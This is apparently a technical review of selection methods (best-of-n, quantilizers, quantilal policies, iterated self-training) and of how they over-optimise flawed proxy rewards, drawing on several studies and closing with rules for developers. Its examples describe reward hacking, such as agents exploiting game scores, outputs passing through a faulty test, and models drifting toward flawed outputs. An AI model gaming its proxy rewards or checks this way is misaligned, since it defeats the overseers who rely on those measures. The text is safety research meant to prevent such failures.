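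In high dimensions, drawing more outputs helps very slowly. The gap between the best of *n* draws and the maximum shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−2/*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Halving the gap takes twice as many draws in 2 dimensions, but 1,024 times as many in 20.

In high dimensions, nearly all of the near-optimal region also lies close to its edge. The outer tenth of its radius contains 19% of the region in 2 dimensions and 88% in 20. A system that picks at random from everything within 0.01 of the maximum score therefore loses 0.005 on average in 2 dimensions and 0.009 in 20, so in high dimensions it uses up most of the tolerance.

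This can be an advantage if the proxy's error is at the peak. Suppose every output within 0.05 of the centre is worthless. A maximiser always returns one of these. A random draw from the near-optimal region returns a worthless output 25% of the time in 2 dimensions, but only about once in a million draws in 20. The advantage disappears if the error depends on a single feature. If every output to the left of the centre is worthless, half of the region is worthless in any number of dimensions. A reward model that overrates long answers has this second kind of error, so high dimension does not make random draws safer.

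Uniform sampling is useless for text because a random string of 200 tokens is practically never a readable paragraph. A learned base distribution avoids this by starting near good outputs. If it keeps every output within 0.12 of the centre in the 20-dimensional example, 2.6% of them are near-optimal. It can also reduce the number of dimensions that matter: if it gets 18 of the 20 coordinates exactly right and leaves the other two free, the near-optimal share is back to 1%. Selection then becomes practical, but the limit on hidden harm is relative to the learned distribution, which includes any harmful habits the model has learned.

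### A law for one number and a law for many

Formulas derived from small models can mislead when they depend on dimension in a way the formula doesn't show. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, exactly solve a simple model of soft best-of-n. Each question is a long list of numbers, but each answer is a single number. A trained model produces normally distributed guesses, and an automated judge scores each guess by how close it is to the answer it rates highest.

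With a perfect judge who always picks the closest guess, the squared error falls as 1/*n*², which matches the ball formula when *d* = 1. Doubling the number of draws cuts this error to a quarter. For an answer made up of 20 numbers, the ball formula implies that doubling the draws would reduce the error by only about 7%. Halder and Pehlevan allow for such cases with a more general exponent, 2/(1 + β), where β depends on how well the base distribution covers the area around the right answer. Setting β to *d* − 1 gives the ball formula.

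With an imperfect judge, the error can fall and then rise as the number of guesses grows. Suppose the right answer is 1, the model's guesses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge gives its highest score to 3 and lower scores to guesses farther away. A single guess has an expected squared error of 2. Best-of-4 usually returns something near 1, which lowers the error to about 0.5. Best-of-100 usually returns something near 2.5, which raises it to about 2.4. With unlimited draws, the error reaches 4.

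In the same model, when selection is weak, a judge that prefers an answer slightly beyond the right one can do better than a perfect judge, because its error offsets the error in the model generating the answers.

Halder and Pehlevan then tested two small language models on school mathematics, with other models as judges, and again found a best number of draws and a best temperature, so the general pattern held for text as well as for one-number answers. The rate at which extra draws help is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how well the language model covers the right answers.

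### Why the candidates must come from a random pool

Suppose each token of a 200-token text has a base probability of one half. The whole text then has a base probability of 2<sup>−200</sup>, and a system that always returns it raises that probability by a factor of 2<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. This can happen even with an ordinary text, because any particular text of this length is extremely rare. Carey's warning about choosing one fixed action from a continuum therefore applies almost as strongly to long texts.

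Taylor's inequality would allow the expected hidden cost to be 10<sup>60</sup> times the base average. If no output can do more than 1 unit of harm, the expected harm can't exceed 1 unit, but that is true of every rule.

Best-of-100 also returns a single, equally rare text. Its limit is still 100 because the system draws a new pool of candidates each time, and a text can't be chosen unless it is drawn. The random initial pool protects best-of-n in the way that the random final choice protects a quantilizer.

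A developer can easily lose this protection by accident. Fixing the random seed makes the system return the same text each time for the same prompt. The limit still holds if the developer picked the seed at random without looking at the results. But a developer who tries 50 seeds with 100 draws each and keeps the highest-scoring text has run best-of-5,000.

Editing the winning text removes the limit set by the number of draws, because a program that keeps swapping words to raise the proxy reward can reach a text that the model would almost never write. Selecting again after every sentence weakens the limit, because the limits for the individual steps multiply.

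### Carey's three games

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a proxy reward that a maximiser could exploit and recordings of people playing.

| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | Recorded games | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | how far right the car is | minus 1 for every time step | 901 | stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
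| Hopper | average forward lean | 1 per time step, plus distance moved forward | 3,835 | leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | score in the game | score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey built a quantilizer by keeping the fraction *q* of recorded games that scored highest on the proxy and training a neural network to copy their moves. A second network learned to copy the moves from all the games, and a reinforcement-learning agent maximised the proxy.

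The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games, but Hopper was the only game in which one clearly beat the network that copied everything. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too broad.

The paper is also inconsistent about *q*. The methods description gives values from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The clear improvement in Hopper came at *q* = 0.01, far below the range in the methods. At that setting the network learned from only about 38 games. Larger values of *q* did not substantially improve on copying everything.

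The theory also failed to predict where quantilizers would do well. Of the three games, it gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out is never positive in that game. Yet quantilizers did best in Hopper. In Video Pinball, lowering *q* didn't produce a clear rise in the proxy reward, so the network evidently failed to reproduce the better games it was copying.

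In Hopper, the network predicted a movement of −1, 0 or 1 for each of three joints, and the robot then made the average of the predicted movements. Demonstrators could not have made an average movement such as 0.3 with the available keys. The limit on the probability ratio does not cover such a movement, so Taylor's guarantee didn't apply to the most successful quantilizer in the paper.

These results are good evidence that copying selected demonstrations can avoid a maximiser's worst failures, but much weaker evidence about drawing at random from the exact top fraction. A language model that writes 100 answers and returns one of the best ten at random avoids both problems in Carey's set-up, since it needs no extra training and returns only answers it wrote. No published experiment seems to test this rule on text, although a limited search could have missed one. The nearest evidence is for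 soft best-of-n, which kept the true reward almost level in Khalaf and colleagues' tests on language models.

### A robot whose score has known errors

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot arm and controlled how wrong the proxy was, which Carey's games did not. Every five control steps, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction proposed up to 75 candidates, each a short sequence of movements. A physics simulator predicted what each candidate would do and scored it, weighting progress and safety equally.

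The researchers then put errors into this simulator but not into the simulated world where the robot acted. One version added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran 60 cases ten times each and counted how often the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule, for example by touching a simulated human hand.

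| Score used for selection | Safe completion, top scorer | Episodes with a violation | Safe completion, soft best-of-n | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (one candidate) | 43.8% | 10.3% | | |
| accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% | | |
| noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

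Selecting the top scorer among 75 candidates was better on average than not selecting, even with a faulty simulator. Pooled over the three kinds of error, safe completion rose to 47.0% and violations fell to 9.1%. The faulty simulator gave about half of the accurate simulator's improvement in safe completion, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

On some tasks, completion rates were lower with more candidates. When the arm responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest set of human-safety tasks fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Completion of a drinks-can handover task with noisy positions fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75.

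Khattar and colleagues say they chose these examples after seeing the results, and each percentage for a single task comes from only ten episodes. The fall on the human-safety tasks is more believable, because it was about the same size (from 77% to 64%) when they used 18 runs per case. But the average proxy reward on those tasks was also lower with 75 candidates than with 30, so this isn't a clear example of over-optimisation.

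A frying-pan task is a cleaner example. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the noisy simulator's average score for the chosen movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while the accurate simulator's score for the same movements fell from just above zero to just below it. The robot almost never finished the task with the noisy simulator, but its success rate reached 100% with the accurate one.

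Filtering out candidates that the simulator predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem. The researchers took the saved candidates from the noisy-position runs, discarded those with a predicted violation, and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. This choice was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. A larger pool contains more unsafe movements that the faulty simulator predicts to be safe.

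Soft best-of-n helped modestly. For each error, the table shows the result at the selection strength that Khattar and colleagues highlight, out of four they tried on the same 60 cases, so it probably overstates the benefit. Two of the results beat the accurate simulator's 49.8%. That could be chance, since each figure comes from 600 episodes, or it could be because the accurate simulator predicts only five control steps ahead and so is also just a proxy for finishing the task safely.

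Calibration on a few tasks did not transfer reliably to others. The researchers chose new weights for progress and safety using three cases for each of two errors in the simulated arm's response, then tested the weights on the other 57. When the arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9%. When it responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. For noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero even though all 60 cases were available, and violations rose slightly.

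The study isn't about text, and its robot makes many decisions in a row, so it's harder to compare with choosing one answer. But results improved over the pooled tasks and got worse on particular ones, which is a reason to check a selection rule separately on each kind of prompt.

### Penalising unusual text

If a reward model is accurate on ordinary text and unreliable on unusual text, one remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call their version of this *caution*. It works as follows:

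1. Collect ordinary answers from the language model.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for those answers.
3. For each new candidate, measure how far the predictor's output is from the reward model's actual features.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy reward, and return the candidate with the highest total.

The predictor was trained only on ordinary answers, so a large error suggests that a candidate is unusual. The method needs no human judgements beyond those used to train the reward model.

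Yu and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions. Each cell shows the highest accuracy reached with up to 512 draws, then the accuracy at 512.

| Question set | Proxy reward alone | Proxy reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
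|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak by about 3 points. The paper's text describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of draws, but the table shows a 1.5-point fall from the peak.

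On the two harder sets, choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the proxy reward worked best, so these results show that unusual answers were often wrong, but not that the penalty made the proxy reliable. The proxy was so bad on BigBench-Hard that almost every answer chosen by best-of-512 was wrong.

Part of the improvement may come from formatting. The questions asked for the final answer in a particular form, and Yu and colleagues note that many answers to easier problems were correct but in the wrong form. The penalty tended to remove these answers, so it would be useful to compare it with a simple format check.

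The choice of features mattered, though. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's features, the best accuracy at 512 draws was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse than a simple one, apparently because it reproduced the features of unusual answers too well.

### What the caution theory assumes about dimension

Yu and colleagues also analyse a simplified model, which they say is not meant to be realistic. Each text is a list of *d* normally distributed numbers. The true reward depends on only a few directions in this space, called the trusted subspace. The proxy matches the true reward in that subspace but can also depend on any of the other directions.

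In this model, best-of-n gets a fixed share of the true reward that a perfect proxy would get:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+B^2/A^2}}$$

Here *A* is the standard deviation of the true reward and *B* is that of the proxy's error. When they are equal, the share is 71%, which matches the earlier winner's-curse example, where best-of-100 got 1.77 out of a possible 2.5. The number of dimensions affects the share only if it changes *B*. One direction that adds an error variance of 1 lowers the share as much as 100 directions that add 0.01 each.

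The proof limits the penalty's loss to a multiple of the average distance between a text and the trusted subspace. This limit doesn't grow with the number of draws, while the loss of best-of-n does, so the penalty must do better once there are enough draws. But the average distance grows roughly as the square root of the number of untrusted directions, so the number of draws needed can be very large.

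In the next table, *A* and *B* stay at 1, each untrusted direction has a variance of 1, and only the number of untrusted directions changes. The penalty is assumed to measure distance perfectly, and the strength is the smallest that the theorem allows.

| Untrusted directions | True reward, best-of-100 | True reward, 100 draws with penalty | Draws at which the guarantee overtakes best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
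| 1 | 1.77 | at least 2.2 | about 190 |
| 100 | 1.77 | about 1.6 | more than 10<sup>250</sup> |

With 100 untrusted directions, the penalty does more harm than good at any practical number of draws. The cause is the large number of dimensions, which is also why most of the near-optimal region lies near its edge. With this many, nearly all texts are about equally far from the trusted subspace, at a distance of about 10, give or take 0.7. The penalty is therefore nearly the same for all of them and mostly adds noise to the score.

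The success on GSM8K suggests that real answers vary much more in how unusual they are, and that some stand out clearly. A developer can check this by plotting the penalty for a few hundred answers that people have marked right or wrong. If the wrong answers with high proxy rewards don't have larger penalties than the right ones, the method won't help.

The simplified model also can't explain the decline that prompted the work. Its errors are normally distributed and independent of the true reward, so best-of-n keeps improving with more draws, but in the experiments the accuracy of best-of-n fell. The theory shows one way that penalising unusual text can help, but only the experiments give evidence that it reduces over-optimisation.

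### Separating dimension from proxy error

A direct test would vary the dimension of a task while keeping the proxy's error the same. No such test appears to have been published, but the search for one was too small to be sure.

The artificial worlds of Karwowski and colleagues come close. Their random worlds have from 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 possible actions. The dimension of the set of possible behaviours is the number of states times one less than the number of actions, so it ranges from 2 to 1,536. In each run, the researchers made ten proxies by mixing the true reward with a random reward in different proportions. They measured each proxy's error as an angle, where 0 degrees means that the proxy and the true reward rank all behaviours identically.

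True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, but that figure pools all these sizes and angles. A good first step would be to compare worlds of different sizes at the same angle. Comparing them at the same mixing proportion would be misleading, because two random rewards are nearly at right angles in a large world, as the paper notes, but can be at many different angles in a small one.

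The comparison also depends on how error is measured. In Wahi's example with five outputs, the largest error of both proxies is overrating an output by 0.9, yet best-of-2 helps under one and does harm under the other. Their root-mean-square errors on base outputs are 0.13 and 0.64, so the largest error is the wrong quantity to hold fixed.

Even the average squared error isn't enough, because two proxies can match on it and still have differently shaped errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed how much the tail matters. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the tail is light but the error depends on the true reward. The true reward is standard normal, and the proxy has normal errors with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to mediocre outputs. However hard a system selects, the average true reward approaches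 1, whereas with independent errors it would keep growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among outputs with errors, those with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, so they come to dominate.)

However, the result of an experiment that held everything about the error constant would be known in advance. Best-of-n, quantilizers, soft best-of-n and linear weighting choose outputs using only the proxy scores. If two tasks have the same joint distribution of proxy and true rewards, these methods get the same expected true reward on both, regardless of how many dimensions each task has.

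A useful experiment would therefore fix only what developers can easily measure, which is the error on ordinary outputs, and find out whether the errors near the top of the ranking change with dimension. Programming tasks would suit this well, because tests can supply the true reward:

1. Write problems that need 1, 4, 16 or 64 separate functions, and count a program as correct only if every function passes thorough tests.
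2. At each size, keep problems that the language model solves about 20% of the time, so that the base success rate is the same throughout.
3. Train several reward models for each size on different amounts of data, and keep those with the same average squared error on unselected programs.
4. Draw 10,000 programs per problem, rank them by proxy reward, and run the tests on all of them.
5. Plot the share of correct programs against proxy percentile, and calculate how each selection rule would do.

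A second version could keep the same programming problem but let the model add comments and explanations of any length. This would test whether the reward model overrates outputs more when they can vary in ways that don't affect correctness.

If the curves for all sizes coincide, a developer could calibrate a rule on short outputs, which are easier to judge, and use the same setting for long outputs on which the score has a similar measured error. If the best *n* falls as the programs get longer, the error on ordinary outputs understates the risk for long texts, and the developer will need to have long texts from the top of the ranking judged.

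## Long outputs, repeated decisions and repeated training

A system can write a long text by selecting once among complete drafts, or by selecting after every sentence or token, as SITAlign does. Agents that act over time often select at every decision, like the robot arm in Khattar and colleagues' study. Selecting repeatedly weakens the limit on the probability ratio, because the ratios of the separate choices multiply.

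Suppose a text has 100 steps. A quantilizer that ranks whole texts with *q* = 0.1 makes no text more than 10 times as likely as before. Using *q* = 0.5 at each step discards the worse half of the possible next steps and can double the probability of those it keeps. Over 100 steps, a whole text can become 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, times as likely. Keeping the limit at 10 would require *q* to be about 0.977 at every step.

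The table compares these settings when the proxy reward of a text is the sum of 100 independent step scores, each standard normal.

| Selection | Largest probability ratio | Average gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| among whole texts, *q* = 0.1 | 10 | 17.5 |
| at every step, *q* = 0.977 | 10 | 5.5 |
| at every step, *q* = 0.5 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 80 |

For the same limit, selecting among whole texts gains about three times as much as stepwise selection. Stepwise selection needs far less text for a given gain, though. Best-of-2 at every step gains 56 with only as much text as two complete drafts, while best-of-n among whole texts would need tens of millions of drafts to match it. But stepwise selection moves much further from the base distribution, because KL divergences add up over the steps. Best-of-2 at 100 steps comes to about 19 nats, close to the 20 nats with which Cohen and colleagues'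 simulated teacher learned to say nothing.

### When costs multiply and when they add

The factor of 2<sup>100</sup> matters when harm depends on the whole history. Suppose a trading system either adds to a position or reduces it each day, and the base distribution gives each action a probability of one half. The firm goes bankrupt only if the system adds on 100 days in a row, which has a base probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>. If adding always has the higher expected profit, a quantilizer that chooses each day separately with *q* = 0.5 adds every day, so the firm is certain to go bankrupt even though each day's choice is ordinary. If the quantilizer instead chooses among complete 100-day plans with *q* = 0.1, the probability of bankruptcy is at most about 10<sup>−29</sup>.

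Expected costs only add across steps when each step has its own separate cost and the base distribution's average cost for the next step is low in every situation the system can reach. If that average is at most *k*, a quantilizer's expected cost over *T* steps is at most *Tk*/*q*. With *k* = 0.0001, *q* = 0.5 and 100 steps, this limit is 0.02, twice the limit for the base distribution.

The condition must hold in every situation, including rare ones. Suppose a software agent seldom logs in as an administrator, but when it does, 10% of its subsequent steps delete something important. The average harm in ordinary sessions is tiny. If the proxy rewards speed and the agent works faster as an administrator, selection will make those logins common, and the relevant *k* is then 0.1. A designer should therefore start the base model from situations that the selecting system actually reaches, and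 measure the harm there.

### Quantilal policies

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) applies quantilization to a finite Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states and actions in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state *s* has a known proxy reward *R*(*s*) and an unknown penalty *P*(*s*) that is never negative. A reference policy σ, which is a trusted rule for choosing actions, replaces the base distribution, and its average penalty is at most 1.

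Let *Z*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. A *quantilal* policy maximises the average of *R* − η*P* in the worst case, where η sets how much the penalty matters. As in Taylor's single-choice proof, the worst case puts the whole penalty on the state whose share of time rises by the largest factor. The policy therefore maximises

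$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)R(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}.$$

The second term depends on the total time spent in each state, so it doesn't multiply with the number of steps.

For example, suppose a robot spends each minute in a laboratory, an office or a corridor, which give proxy rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. After each minute in the laboratory, it must spend a minute in the corridor. The reference policy spends 10%, 30% and 60% of its time in the three places, and η = 0.1. In the long run, the policies compare as follows.

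| Policy | Laboratory | Office | Corridor | Proxy reward | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| maximiser | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| quantilal | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The quantilal policy at most doubles the time spent in any one place. One way to follow it is to go from the laboratory to the corridor, then to the office, and to leave the office for the laboratory with a probability of one third each minute.

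There is always a quantilal policy that is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the step number. Given any quantilal policy, a designer can average its action probabilities over all the histories that lead to the same state at the same step. The averaged policy spends the same time in each state, so it has the same guarantee. If the weight of later steps shrinks by a constant factor λ, the designer can also average over steps to get a stationary policy, which depends only on the state. Unlike ordinary optimal policies, which can always be deterministic, quantilal policies often have to choose actions at random.

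Kosoy's algorithm finds an exact quantilal policy with a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve in polynomial time:

1. Let φ(*s*, *a*) be the unknown share of time spent in state *s* taking action *a*. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1.
2. Require the time in each state to equal (1 − λ) times its starting probability plus λ times the time that flows into it from other steps.
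3. Rule out states that the reference policy never visits.
4. Maximise the average proxy reward minus η times the largest ratio.
5. In each state, take each action with probability proportional to φ(*s*, *a*).

The method needs a known model of the world, and each state must record everything that the penalty depends on. In the trading example, that is only the length of the current run of additions, so about 100 states are enough. For a language model, the state is generally the whole text so far. A 200-token text then needs about 10<sup>940</sup> states, which is far too many even for an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states.

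### Sampling among states when some rewards are corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, assume instead that the proxy reward is exactly right in all but a few states. In those corrupt states, it can be anything between 0 and 1. They first prove that some assumption is necessary. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every world has a counterpart with the same proxy rewards and the opposite true rewards, and no agent can tell the two apart.

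Suppose at most *m* of the |*S*| states are corrupt. An agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with a proxy reward of at least δ, and stays there. The analysis assumes that the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any of them, and that good states are common, meaning that at most a fraction δ of all states have a true reward below δ.

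At least (1 − δ)|*S*| states then qualify. At most *m* of them are corrupt, and at worst those are worth nothing, so the expected true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{m}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(*m*/|*S*|), which limits the long-run regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(*m*/|*S*|))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this regret limit is about 0.06.

Most real tasks don't let an agent stay in one state and collect rewards. Everitt and colleagues explain why the obvious extension to these tasks, sampling among high-reward policies, fails. If many routes lead to one corrupt state, most high-reward policies may get their reward there, so choosing among them at random doesn't protect against the corruption. A coding agent has the same problem if a thousand different transcripts all pass because of one faulty test.

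Their general agent instead samples among policies that collect reward from separate sets of states. Its guarantee is weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling, and they call the agent unsuitable for practical use. A quantilal policy handles the many routes to the corrupt state more simply, because it limits the time spent in that state, whichever route the agent takes. But it needs a reference policy that rarely enters the corrupt state.

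They tested the simpler agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with a softmax version of Q-learning, which picks actions at random but favors those it values highly. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

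| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

If the agent chose evenly among the goals and the corrupt tile, it would get 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are mostly close to these values. With one goal and δ = 0.8, the agent got only 0.05, so it evidently ended up on the corrupt tile nearly every time.

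The agent chooses once and keeps that choice, so each run is mostly good or mostly bad. Choosing again every day would even out the results but make at least one bad choice much more likely. If each choice has a 5% chance of being flawed, a hundred independent choices will include at least one flawed choice 99.4% of the time. Choosing repeatedly is therefore sensible when a flawed choice does little harm and the harm is temporary, but dangerous when a single flawed choice can't be undone.

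### Training a model on its own best outputs

Selection also compounds when a developer trains a model to reproduce its own selected outputs. The trained model gives the benefit of best-of-n from a single draw, which saves computing power. One round of this training only matches best-of-n from the original model, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes, so developers have an incentive to repeat it.

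*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows how selection compounds when a model is repeatedly trained to reproduce its own best-of-*n* outputs. Best-of-*n* returns an output at or below percentile *u* only if all *n* draws are, which has probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>. If the new model reproduces those outputs perfectly, a share *u*<sup>*n*</sup> of its own outputs fall in that range, and best-of-*n* from the new model reduces the share to (*u*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an unchanged proxy, *R* rounds of best-of-*n* are therefore exactly the same as one round of best-of-(*n*<sup>*R*</sup>). For example, five rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-1,024. Quantilizers compound in the same way, so ten rounds with *q* = 0.5 keep only the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution.

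The table applies this to the one-per-cent example.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent *n* | Average proxy percentile | Flawed outputs | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.94 | 15% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.98 | 47% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.996 | 92% | −0.85 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

A developer who compares each model only with the one before it won't notice any change in the strength of selection, because in every round an output becomes at most 4 times as likely and the KL divergence from the previous model is 0.64.

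Sessa and colleagues present repeated training as a way to avoid choosing *n* in advance, and they used a version of it to train several of Google's open Gemma models. On a summarisation task, the proxy reward levelled off when the model was trained to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 sampling from the original model, but it kept rising when the reference model was updated during training. They acknowledge that too large an *n* causes over-optimisation. Their training curves plot only the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the original model, so readers can't tell from them where the true reward peaked.

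The general tendency doesn't depend on an exact fit to best-of-n, although real training fits imperfectly and a model may never reproduce some rare outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on samples chosen by reward converges on the highest-reward outputs, while the variation in reward disappears. This optimizes human preferences only if the reward used to choose the samples matches what people want.

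Mixing original data into each round can stop the drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) cites earlier work in which real data kept a repeatedly trained model from moving too far from its original distribution. The amount matters, though. If a share *w* of each round's training data comes from the original model and the rest from best-of-n, the limit on the probability ratio changes from *r* to

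$$w+(1-w)\,n\,r.$$

With best-of-4, this never exceeds 4 in any round if *w* = 0.8, but it more than doubles every round if *w* = 0.5.

### Penalties measured against the previous stage

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar weakness if each stage measures the penalty against the model from the previous stage. By the exponential formula for the best policy, every stage multiplies an output's relative probability by exp(*R*(*y*)/β), where *R*(*y*) is the reward. After *K* stages with the same reward, the result is

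$$\pi_K(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A single stage with a penalty of β/*K* would produce the same result, so ten stages at β = 1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.1. In the earlier example, a flawed output with a base probability of one in a million appears 2.2% of the time after ten stages and 99.8% of the time after twenty. The tenth stage has a KL divergence of 0.008 nats from the ninth, so a check against the previous model would detect almost no change.

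The strength of repeated best-of-n grows much faster because each round ranks outputs against better ones than the round before. Five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. If every round instead weighted outputs by their percentile under the original model, five rounds would be equivalent to only best-of-16.

### Experiments that measured true reward

A search found no experiment that repeats best-of-n training and measures the true reward after each round. In the closest study, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a 410-million-parameter model, collecting new preferences on its latest outputs before each round. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the preference labels and the true reward.

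The best approach was, in every round, to train a new proxy on all the preferences collected so far and restart from the original model. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergence. Some over-optimisation remained, and the gains had slowed after three rounds.

Continuing from the latest model was much worse. That run over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with average true reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. A matching run that combined preferences the same way but restarted from the original model improved every round. This is fairly direct evidence for restarting from the same model each round, although the models were small and the KL penalty was very weak. Wolf and colleagues also point out that restarting gives up whatever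 further training of the latest model might have gained.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 150 training steps against an overly lenient checker that was left unchanged brought the proxy reward to 0.94, while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training the same model on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.87.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested whether fresh judgements help. In each of ten rounds, they sampled 512 short programs and chose the 32 that a learned verifier scored highest. With a frozen verifier, the true reward of the chosen programs fell from 0.154 to 0.125. When they ran the chosen programs and retrained the verifier on the results, the true reward rose to 0.306. The program generator stayed the same, so the experiment tests an updated proxy but not repeated training of the model.

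They also report an experiment that trained the generator with reinforcement learning. With a frozen reward model, the true reward fell by 90%. Checking 10% of outputs by running them, and retraining the reward model on the results, kept the true reward six times as high. If the 90% is measured from the starting level and the sixfold figure compares final rewards, the true reward still fell by about 40% in the second run.

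### Budgets for episodes and training rounds

The first practical rule is to set the limit on *q* for the whole episode, meaning everything the system does from the start of a task to the end. If harm can depend on the whole history, the product of the *q* values at each step must be at least that limit. With a limit of 0.1 and the same *q* for each of five decisions, *q* can be as low as 0.63. It's usually better to apply the whole limit to one important choice, such as the overall plan, and sample from the base distribution everywhere else.

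The second rule is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and measure every later model against it. The average log ratio of the later model's probability to the original's, over complete outputs sampled from the later model, estimates the KL divergence. Selection at deployment also counts toward the total, so three rounds of best-of-4 training followed by best-of-16 at deployment amount to best-of-1,024 (4 × 4 × 4 × 16).

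The third is to recalibrate after each round, using outputs from the new model. In the one-per-cent example, judgements made after one round of best-of-4 would show that a further round of best-of-2 raises the true reward from 0.72 to 0.73, while another round of best-of-4 lowers it to 0.64. Reddy M and Karmakar found that labelling the outputs a system currently selects was about ten times as efficient as labelling random ones. Their automatic alarm for a drifting reward model failed its first test, so checking on a fixed schedule is safer than waiting for a warning.

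If the developer also uses the same judgements to retrain the proxy, they need a separate set to test it. A better proxy changes which outputs become more common, but five rounds of best-of-4 can still make an output 1,024 times as likely. When recalibration gives a best *n* of 1, the developer should stop training on selected outputs until the proxy improves.
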